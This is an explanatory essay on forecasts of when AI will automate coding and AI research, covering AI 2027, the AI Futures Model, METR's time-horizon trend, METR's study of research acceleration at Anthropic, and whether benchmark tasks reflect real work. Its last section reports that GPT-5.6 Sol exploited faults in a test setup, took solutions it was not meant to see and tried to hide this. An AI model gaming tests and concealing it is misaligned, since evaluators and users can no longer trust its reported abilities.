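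The best-known forecast to use a steepening curve is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario has coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI pass the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrive by early 2028. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timetable was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

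Those medians were for a "superhuman coder", a more demanding target than the later automated coder. A superhuman coder would be as productive as an AI company with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster.

The simpler of the project's two models started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It assigned about 40% probability to an exponential curve and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. It then shortened the remaining time to allow for AI's help with the research. Lifland put the horizon needed for a superhuman coder at ten years, while a co-author put it at six weeks.

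titotal's main objection was that the steepening curve largely fixed the date by itself. With these numbers T/(1 − r) is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts and whatever the target. Lifland's target is 80 times his co-author's. On the exponential curve, that difference is worth 28 months. On the steepening curve, the two targets are 37 and 29 months away, so a large disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs shrinks to under eight months. A Reddit user tested the full model by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. It still gave a median date of 2035.

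The project had little evidence for the 10% figure and, in the first version, treated it as certain. It also left out uncertainty about the starting horizon, despite the wide error bars on METR's chart. titotal found that even the version labelled exponential was steeper than METR's trend, because it assumed that AI would speed up research. Applied to past years, the formula for that speedup implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated AI's contribution at between 3% and 30%.

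The project preferred a more complicated model, and its defenders argued that the simple one therefore mattered less. The preferred model first estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, then added time for the abilities that RE-Bench doesn't test. But for the first step, each forecaster entered a range of dates into the simulation instead of using the curve that the researchers had fitted to RE-Bench. One forecaster's most likely year was 2025, well before the date that the curve gave.

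Lifland read titotal's draft, corrected errors in it and accepted several of the criticisms, though he continued to disagree about method. He agreed to withdraw one argument for the steepening curve, that companies now release models sooner after training them. Shorter delays make progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it is, so they were a reason to expect slower growth. He also agreed that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* curve did not represent the model's output. In June 2025 he published a revised version that gave the 10% figure a range of possible values.

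These changes did not solve the basic problem. If the horizon must become infinite within a few years, the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's choice of r, although it appears to depend on the data.

### The AI Futures Model

The project replaced both models in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) still starts from METR's trend, but measures progress in effective compute rather than months. Effective compute is the amount of computing power a developer would need to train an equally good model with today's methods. It equals the computing power actually used, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, S. If a company trains with three times the computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

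The model converts METR's trend into a relationship between effective compute and time horizon, and extends it until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. A difficulty factor sets the shape of the curve. At 1, every doubling of the horizon requires the same proportional increase in effective compute, which makes the curve exponential. At 0.9, each doubling requires 10% less progress than the one before, so the curve steepens, and above 1 it flattens.

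This gives the effective compute that an automated coder requires. To find the date, the model has to predict how fast effective compute will grow. Software efficiency follows the equation

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

where R is research effort and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by S shows that efficiency grows at a rate of R/S^β. If β is 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles, merely to keep the growth rate where it was. The model calculates research effort from the amount of coding work done, the computing power available for experiments, and the researchers' skill in choosing experiments. As AI takes over more of the coding, research effort rises and effective compute grows faster.

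The trend can steepen if longer tasks require less additional progress or if AI speeds up the research. Slower growth in computing power or staff has the opposite effect. Modeling all of this takes many adjustable settings, which some readers found overwhelming. METR mentions that one of its researchers has published a simplified model.

The forecasters adjust the model's output by judgement, and their median dates for full automation of coding have moved in both directions:

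| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 | First published forecast |
| December 2025 (automated coder) | 2030 | Mid-2032 | AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster doubling of the time horizon |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods of setting the target |

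The December forecast was later mostly because of corrections to the model. With Lifland's median settings and the steepening curve, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research, and a programming bug had exaggerated the benefit from intermediate systems. The other three years came about equally from revised settings (mostly for the horizon trend), slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and the inclusion of computing power for experiments. The project acknowledged that these improvements had changed its forecasts more than new evidence about AI had.

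In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier because of new data. They switched to METR's enlarged suite, added the latest models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change is a judgement about the target, and at four months per doubling it brings his date forward by about six months.

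In August the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons, saying that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder and that people who disagree about the curve's shape get vastly different dates. This is very close to what titotal had said a year earlier. Its model now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and some weight to revenue.

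Using the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2, where 1 means no speed-up, and thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. He expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20. Going from an excess of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. If current uplift is only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the target is 8.9 doublings away and the date moves to spring 2030. The uplift target is easier to justify than a horizon of one year or 125 years, but the starting point is much less certain.

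The project also clarified in August that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Comparing these dates with forecasts that allow for regulation or a pause makes the disagreement about technology look larger than it is.

Lifland's much larger shift in November, to a median of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, followed METR's investigation of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI's help. In December 2025, Lifland's settings had implied that AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,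 in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The forecasts now depend less on whether long tasks get easier and more on whether this research speed-up is real and keeps growing.

### How much the shape still moves the date

Kokotajlo reported that when he replaced the steepening curve with an exponential one in December and left his other settings alone, the model's date for an automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Shortening the doubling time to about four months, close to the rate since 2024, brought the date forward to 2030.

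Lifland's settings are more sensitive because he required a horizon of 125 years, while Kokotajlo required three at the time. A commenter on the December post started from the website's default settings, which use Lifland's requirement, and raised the difficulty factor to 0.99, so that each doubling was only 1% easier than the last. This moved the automated coder's arrival to January 2040, about nine years later than the median from Lifland's settings. Keeping the original factor but lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months gave a date of December 2039.

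Simple arithmetic accounts for only part of that delay. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on METR's chart at the time, had an 80% horizon of roughly an hour, assuming that was a fifth of its 50% horizon. A horizon of 125 working years is nearly 18 doublings longer. If the first doubling took Lifland's 5.5 months and each one after it was 1% quicker than the last, the horizon would reach that length around the middle of 2033. The other six or seven years probably come from the forecasting model's slower growth in computing power and research staff in the 2030s. With a straighter curve, the horizon is still short of 125 working years when that slowdown begins.

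With the November 2026 figures, the shape of the trend affects the forecast much less. Starting from an 80% horizon of eight hours, AI meets Kokotajlo's one-year requirement in April 2029 if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, AI meets it in August 2028, eight months sooner. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are May 2031 and April 2029. The two assumptions gave dates five to nine years apart in December 2025, and now give dates between eight months and about two years apart, as long as the inputs keep growing and the fast doubling time is real.

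### Whether the horizon has to become infinite

Kokotajlo's main argument for a steepening trend is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. He defines the time horizon as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a human. Once AI is better at every length, no such point exists and the horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the trend must steepen at some stage.

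He illustrates this by imagining how a person and an AI improve their work as they spend longer on a task. The AI starts ahead because it is quick and knows a lot, but the person gains more from each extra hour and eventually overtakes it. Kokotajlo's horizon is the point where the person catches up. That point moves further out as AI gets better at using extra time, and it disappears once the AI gains as much per hour as the person. A fairly ordinary improvement can therefore increase the horizon from months to infinity.

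The argument is sound for that definition, but METR defines a model's horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time, regardless of how well people do. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could outperform them at every length and still have a finite horizon. The *AI 2027* team acknowledged this in its original write-up, but added that horizons might still become extremely long.

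Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog raised a related objection. One, a physicist, pointed out that software engineers spend perhaps ten years of their working lives engineering software, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. Computers, for example, play chess far better than any grandmaster without solving infinitely long puzzles. Another reader compared AI with computer chips. Better computers helped engineers design better chips, which could have produced faster-than-exponential growth, but transistor density rose only exponentially for decades because other things were getting harder.

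A commenter on the December post found a weakness that matters more for the model. If the horizon does shoot up at a certain level of effective compute, that is a fact about METR's scale and doesn't reduce the effective compute needed to replace a company's programmers. A forecaster who adopts a steeper curve should therefore probably also raise the required horizon, which cancels part of the change. The project replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence of an automated coder. But Kokotajlo had already questioned whether to keep his three-year horizon requirement when he tried the exponential curve.

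He also thought the faster growth since 2024 probably wasn't the start of the upward bend. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones that nobody expects to go to infinity, and companies had just begun to use far more reinforcement learning.

### What could slow the trend

Reinforcement learning may have given developers a boost that they can't repeat. The same discussion quotes Toby Ord's estimate from October 2025 that developers had increased the computing power for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would make training about a million times as expensive. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning adds less than 1% to the training bill when it starts at 0.1% of the budget, but makes the bill 5.5 times as large when it starts at half.

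In December, this persuaded Kokotajlo to expect growth to fall back towards its long-run average, and he thought a slowdown more likely than not within a year or two. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. None had appeared in METR's results by November 2026. Lifland replied to the commenter that his own doubling time of 5.5 months already allowed for a temporary boost, because it was longer than the recent one. He added that capabilities which are expensive at first quickly become cheap. Other readers disagreed about whether pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, could take over as the source of progress. One expected much larger data centres to revive it. Another answered that no company had wanted to pay for a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's, probably because good data was scarce.

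Budgets have a firmer limit, because companies can't keep multiplying them once they take up a large share of the economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the leading AI companies' revenue in late 2025 at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the output of the whole world economy. The project treats that date as a rough forecast of when AI will do most of the world's work. If AI turns out less useful than that, spending should slow. Chip production, energy supplies and the number of people who can be trained as researchers could become limits sooner.

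How much a slowdown in inputs would affect AI progress depends on what drives the trend. One commenter argued that a straight line against time is the best guide until AI approaches full automation of coding, because forces that bend such lines up and down have tended to cancel out in other industries. Another commenter cited a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, which compared steady improvement over time with Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed proportion whenever cumulative production doubles. Wright's law did only slightly better, because production usually grows exponentially too. If AI follows a similar rule, the horizon trend has looked straight partly because investment has grown steadily, and it should bend if investment growth speeds up or slows down.

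The recent acceleration has the same ambiguity. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Both could be right if the extra spending went to other things, such as data and staff. If the acceleration depends on rising budgets, it will fade when they stop rising so quickly, but it could last longer if it comes from AI helping with research.

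METR also looked for obstacles that might slow Anthropic over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR found no sign of a major one in algorithms, computing power or data, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times while investigating. Zvi points out that Anthropic removed this analysis from the published report, so outsiders can't check it.

Only a severe slowdown could account for forecasts of 2050 by itself. If the first doubling from a 40-hour horizon takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% longer than the last, AI reaches a horizon of one working year in January 2029, six months later than on the exponential curve. Delaying that until 2050 would require each doubling to take about 2.25 times as long as the one before, and the fifth alone would take more than seven years.

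## How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI does part of the research, each later doubling of its time horizon takes less time. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows from 40 hours to a working year in 20 months, or in ten if research runs twice as fast from the start. For a forecaster who thinks AI lacks some capability that researchers would need another 20 years to discover, the same speed-up could save ten years instead of ten months, but only if AI speeds up all of the work. If AI doubles the speed of only half the work, the discovery still takes 15 years.

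Forecasters can easily count AI's speed-up of AI research twice. AI already helped build the recent models behind METR's figure of 3.6 months, so only a further speed-up would shorten that figure.

### The feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop in AI research. AI agents write code and run experiments, so a company finds better training methods sooner. With those methods, it can train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model can then do a larger share of the research.

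Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady improvement has required more and more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This requires a gain in capability to speed up research enough to produce an even larger gain.

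They tested this condition with Epoch's capability index. On their estimates, 1% more research effort eventually makes training methods about 1% more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. A one-point gain therefore has to raise research effort by about 15% to produce another point:

1 (return to research) × 0.15 (extra effort per point) × 6.5 (points per unit of efficiency) ≈ 1

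To estimate the actual return, Cunningham and colleagues used reports from Anthropic's engineers that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. AI's help had been hard to detect in early 2025, and Anthropic's models had since gained 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers overestimated their productivity gain, so the true return was probably lower. In September 2026 they concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

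A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9%, one extra point leads to nearly 0.6 of a point more, which leads to another third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. On these figures, AI's help would eventually more than double the pace of progress, but the company would have to keep adding chips and staff to maintain it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction with a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. Rapid progress doesn't prove that a company has passed the threshold, and a company can pass it before any acceleration is visible.

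### Where the loop can stall

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Work that took 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28, so research runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, and research could never run more than five times faster. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

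| Share of work AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Making AI faster soon stops speeding up research unless AI also takes over more of the work. Automating the last few human tasks makes an enormous difference, so research could speed up modestly for years and then abruptly when AI learns to do them.

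The formula assumes that research always needs the same mix of work, but researchers can do more of the work that has become faster. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon study, doesn't think they did eight times as much research. But he calculates that, under standard economic assumptions and if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree.

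One reader of Kwa's note pointed out that if coding took half of researchers' time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double their code output. An eightfold increase suggests either that coding used to take nearly all their time or that they now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. The second seems more likely, and the extra code is probably less valuable.

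Experiments also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. An agent that writes an experiment in a minute still has to wait for the result. Better researchers may need fewer experiments because they choose them well. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far labour can replace computing power, but it was inconclusive.

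Some better methods may also help only very large models. There is evidence that training methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones. If so, even brilliant automated researchers would have to wait for bigger data centres. However, companies may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models. If chips became scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that need fewer chips.

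Other improvements have a natural limit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, no matter how capable the AI rewriting it is. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Progress could then come in spurts that end when the parts AI cannot improve become the bottleneck.

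### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers to the work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. It did not pay METR, but it supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

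METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. METR fitted one growth rate to Anthropic's scores before October 2025 and another to its scores since then. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

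Weighing all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration at first, in late 2025, but guessed that AI caused about 80% of it by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI sped up research by a factor of about 1.7 (2 / 1.2).

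The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval implies. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate the change since then, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may overstate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team disagreed on some points, although the group as a whole believed that the pace had doubled.

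Outsiders cannot settle these questions because they cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it from METR's report of about 100 pages to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much".

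### What the companies' own measurements add

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR measured. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and soon afterwards said Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. By October, employees answering informal polls on the company's chat system estimated a factor of about 12 for the newest internal model. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Under the bottleneck formula, research would run only twice as fast if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged.

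The employees may also be wrong about how much AI speeds them up. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, AI slowed experienced programmers down. In its February 2026 progress report, METR found signs that newer models speed programmers up, but it could no longer trust the method. Some programmers had refused to take part or kept some of their work out of the trial, and METR thinks the raw results therefore understate the true gain.

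METR (2026) also ran a broader survey of technical workers in the spring. Respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such effects in the past.

| Stated in 2026 | Source | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic researchers, via Todd | Own productivity with Opus 4.6 | 2 (median) |
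| April | Anthropic staff, via Todd | Own productivity with Mythos Preview | 4 (geometric mean) |
| May | Technical workers, via METR | Value of own work | 1.4–2 |
| July | Kwa | Researchers' productivity, inferred from merged code | Above 2 |
| October | Anthropic staff, via The Indian Express | Own productivity with the newest internal model | About 12 |
| November | METR | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3–3) |

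Companies also measure how much of their research AI does. In a September post, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign of how valuable the agents have become. But both figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster their research goes. If results don't keep up with the growing use of agents, a self-sustaining loop also becomes harder to reach, because the company gets less progress for each unit of research effort.

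### What changed between September and November

Anthropic's pace probably changed much less over the autumn than outsiders' knowledge of it did. In August, the company's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to Zvi, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 in late September still gave only a lower bound of 1.5.

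In November METR had scores from models that finished training as late as October, and it reported a central figure with a range instead of a threshold not yet reached. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said Anthropic's public August document "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic had understated its progress even though a company about to sell shares on the stock market might have a motive to exaggerate it. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated research, judging that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and crudely worded.

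Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion can still hold, because they asked whether the loop could keep accelerating without growing inputs, whereas METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving while its inputs grew. METR's factor of two is close to the 2.3 that Cunningham and colleagues' 9% return would eventually produce, although METR's figure also includes causes other than AI. The employees' new answers, which doubled from about six with Claude Mythos 5 to about 12 a few months later, don't clearly change this. That doubling would reach the threshold of 15% per point only if the models gained at most 4.5 points on the index in between, which is less than two months' progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

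METR's study relies heavily on Anthropic, which produced the benchmark scores, internal surveys and records of computing power, and decided what METR could publish. METR checked whether the figures were plausible and drew its own conclusions, which is an improvement on a company announcement, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. No one has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

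### Whether faster research brings new ideas

Many forecasters, including Lifland, treated the study as evidence for early dates. METR had found a substantial speed-up years before some of them expected one. In August 2025, experts gave only a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. METR found a twofold speed-up only a year later, though this is less than a tripling and uses a different measure. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads, and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In February, before these figures existed, Kwa had used a simplified version of the AI Futures Model to estimate that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

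The case for early dates is strongest if the loop keeps getting stronger. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already passed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Todd's dates assume that AI will take over the remaining work as quickly as it has taken over work since February. The bottleneck calculation gives a reason to doubt this, since companies presumably automate the easiest tasks first.

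Another interpretation is that Anthropic has sped up, but probably not in coming up with new ideas. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a developer can measure success and train towards it. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own. McCandlish interprets METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. A reader of Kwa's note described a similar pattern in product development, where his team could test more ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

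Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by separating narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm faster, from broad ones that matter in most of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving AI on measurable tasks while remaining poor at what Cunningham and colleagues call "vision" and "taste", or at finding a way for models to learn efficiently in new surroundings. In that case the time horizon would keep doubling quickly, but a capability that would take human researchers 20 years to discover would still take most of that time.

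Work to raise benchmark scores may also produce some of the capabilities AI still lacks. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while optimizing only for a benchmark score, discovers a way for models to learn from very few examples and update themselves while in use. That would supply one of the capabilities on Hassabis's list. METR also saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own, but neither its study nor the companies' figures show how often such contributions produce a new idea.

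## Whether benchmark tasks stand for real work

Nearly every trend that forecasters extend is based on tasks that a computer can score. These trends include METR's time horizon, Epoch's capability index, and the version of that index that METR used to judge Anthropic's pace. If AI is much worse at ordinary work than at these tasks, the dates calculated from the trends are too early. They are only a year or two early if the real tasks AI can complete stay a tenth as long as its benchmark results imply, but the error can grow to decades if that fraction keeps shrinking.

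### How tasks get into a benchmark

A benchmark designer needs tasks that many models can attempt many times under identical conditions. At about eight attempts per task, METR's January 2026 suite of 228 tasks requires some 1,800 attempts for each model. Paying experts to mark them all would be very expensive, so a program marks them instead. The designer has to specify in advance what a correct result looks like and give the model everything it needs from the start.

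A lot of paid work is unlike benchmark tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks and involve other people. Sometimes nobody is sure at the start what needs doing, or the goal changes halfway through. People may also disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

METR listed several such differences in its original paper, and Witkin bases much of his criticism of the chart on them. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended tasks or value judgements. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and in few do mistakes have serious consequences. In real work, an engineer who deletes a customer's database can't undo the mistake by restarting the task. All these differences probably make the benchmark easier than the work it represents, so they lengthen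 the measured horizon.

Training makes the bias worse because reinforcement learning also needs a score. Developers can therefore train models most directly on the kind of task that benchmarks contain, and much less directly on work such as choosing a new research direction, an example from Newsroom America. A model could improve quickly on benchmarks and slowly at work that no program can score, even if nobody set out to train for the benchmarks.

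The sciences show a similar gap between exams and research. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best models reached 93% in 2025 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 81.2% for human experts. But the best systems scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which asks them to reproduce the results of astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, another test of research ability, the best system scored 38.8%, against 83.5% for people with doctorates. Newer models have probably raised the lower scores. In medicine the gap is hard to measure, because nearly half of more than 500 clinical AI studies used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data.

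The choice of tasks can also change a trend's slope. METR (2026) had no rigid criteria for choosing the tasks it added in January, and the new suite made its trend line steeper. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method almost guarantees a straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR fits success against the logarithm of task length, so solving a few more tasks multiplies a model's horizon instead of adding a fixed number of hours. METR also mainly plots models it expects to advance the frontier, and developers are trying to improve on this kind of task.

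The argument is right that "exponential" partly reflects the choice of unit, since a chart of the share of tasks solved would look much less dramatic. But it doesn't explain why new models keep solving more tasks at a fairly steady rate. METR's curve-fitting could not have produced that improvement in the models.

### Constant gaps and widening gaps

Suppose a model's horizon on real work is its benchmark horizon divided by k, and k never changes. Real work then follows the same trend with a delay:

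delay = doubling time × log₂(k)

The delay is the same whether the target is a working month or a 40-year career, so a forecaster who accepts the objection can just add that delay to the predicted date.

If the real-work horizon doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, the delay grows with the distance to the target. For example, a benchmark horizon of 40 hours that doubled every 3.6 months would reach a 2,000-hour working year in 20 months. A real-work horizon of four hours would take 32 months at the same pace, but nine years if it doubled only once a year. Defending a date in the 2040s therefore requires evidence about growth rates, not just evidence that benchmarks are unrealistic today.

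### How reliable the AI has to be

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also publishes horizons for 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.2 times the second, a gap of 2.4 doublings, which would take between eight and nine months at 3.6 months per doubling. The gap may be somewhat wider because 16 hours is a lower bound. It may also be narrower, since Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80% figure at four hours.

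The gap was larger for an earlier model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, a record, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. The difference is 3.4 doublings, or a year of progress. But METR had few long tasks, so a handful of lucky or unlucky results could have caused much of it. Over the longer run, METR found nearly the same doubling time at both success rates, as would be expected if the gap were constant.

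Some jobs need far more than 80%. METR's curve gives a rough price for higher standards, using the steepness that Kwa and colleagues' results imply:

| Success required | 50% horizon divided by | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 13 | 3.7 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 95% | 31 | 4.9 | 18 months | 35 months |
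| 99% | 209 | 7.7 | 28 months | 54 months |

The bottom rows are extrapolations. A benchmark can hardly measure 99% reliability, because one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures allowed. Employers may not need that level anyway, since they can check the work and have it redone. Two independent attempts, each with an 80% chance of success, would give at least one success 96% of the time. Repetition helps less in practice, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as GPT-5 did on about a third of those near its horizon. Still, on these figures, requiring 99% instead of 50% adds two to five years, much less than the gap between 2028 and 2050.

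### Scores that cannot be trusted

A benchmark score may also overstate what a model can do. If the tasks or their answers were in the model's training data (contamination), it can reproduce a memorized solution instead of working one out. Faulty grading can raise the score by accepting wrong answers or lower it by rejecting correct ones. A model can also find a way to satisfy the grading program without doing the task.

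METR found serious cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the test setup, extracted solutions it was not meant to see and then tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of the values reliable. The highest is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which equals about 16 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

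Scoring every attempt in which a model cheats as a failure underrates the model, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, while scoring them as successes credits it with work nobody saw it do. For an employer, the lower figure is closer to the truth, because a faked result is worth no more than a failure and someone has to spend time discovering it. METR did not think the model was far ahead of its competitors, so it evidently gave the 270-hour figure little weight. Its suite also had only five tasks of 16 hours or more, far too few to settle the question.

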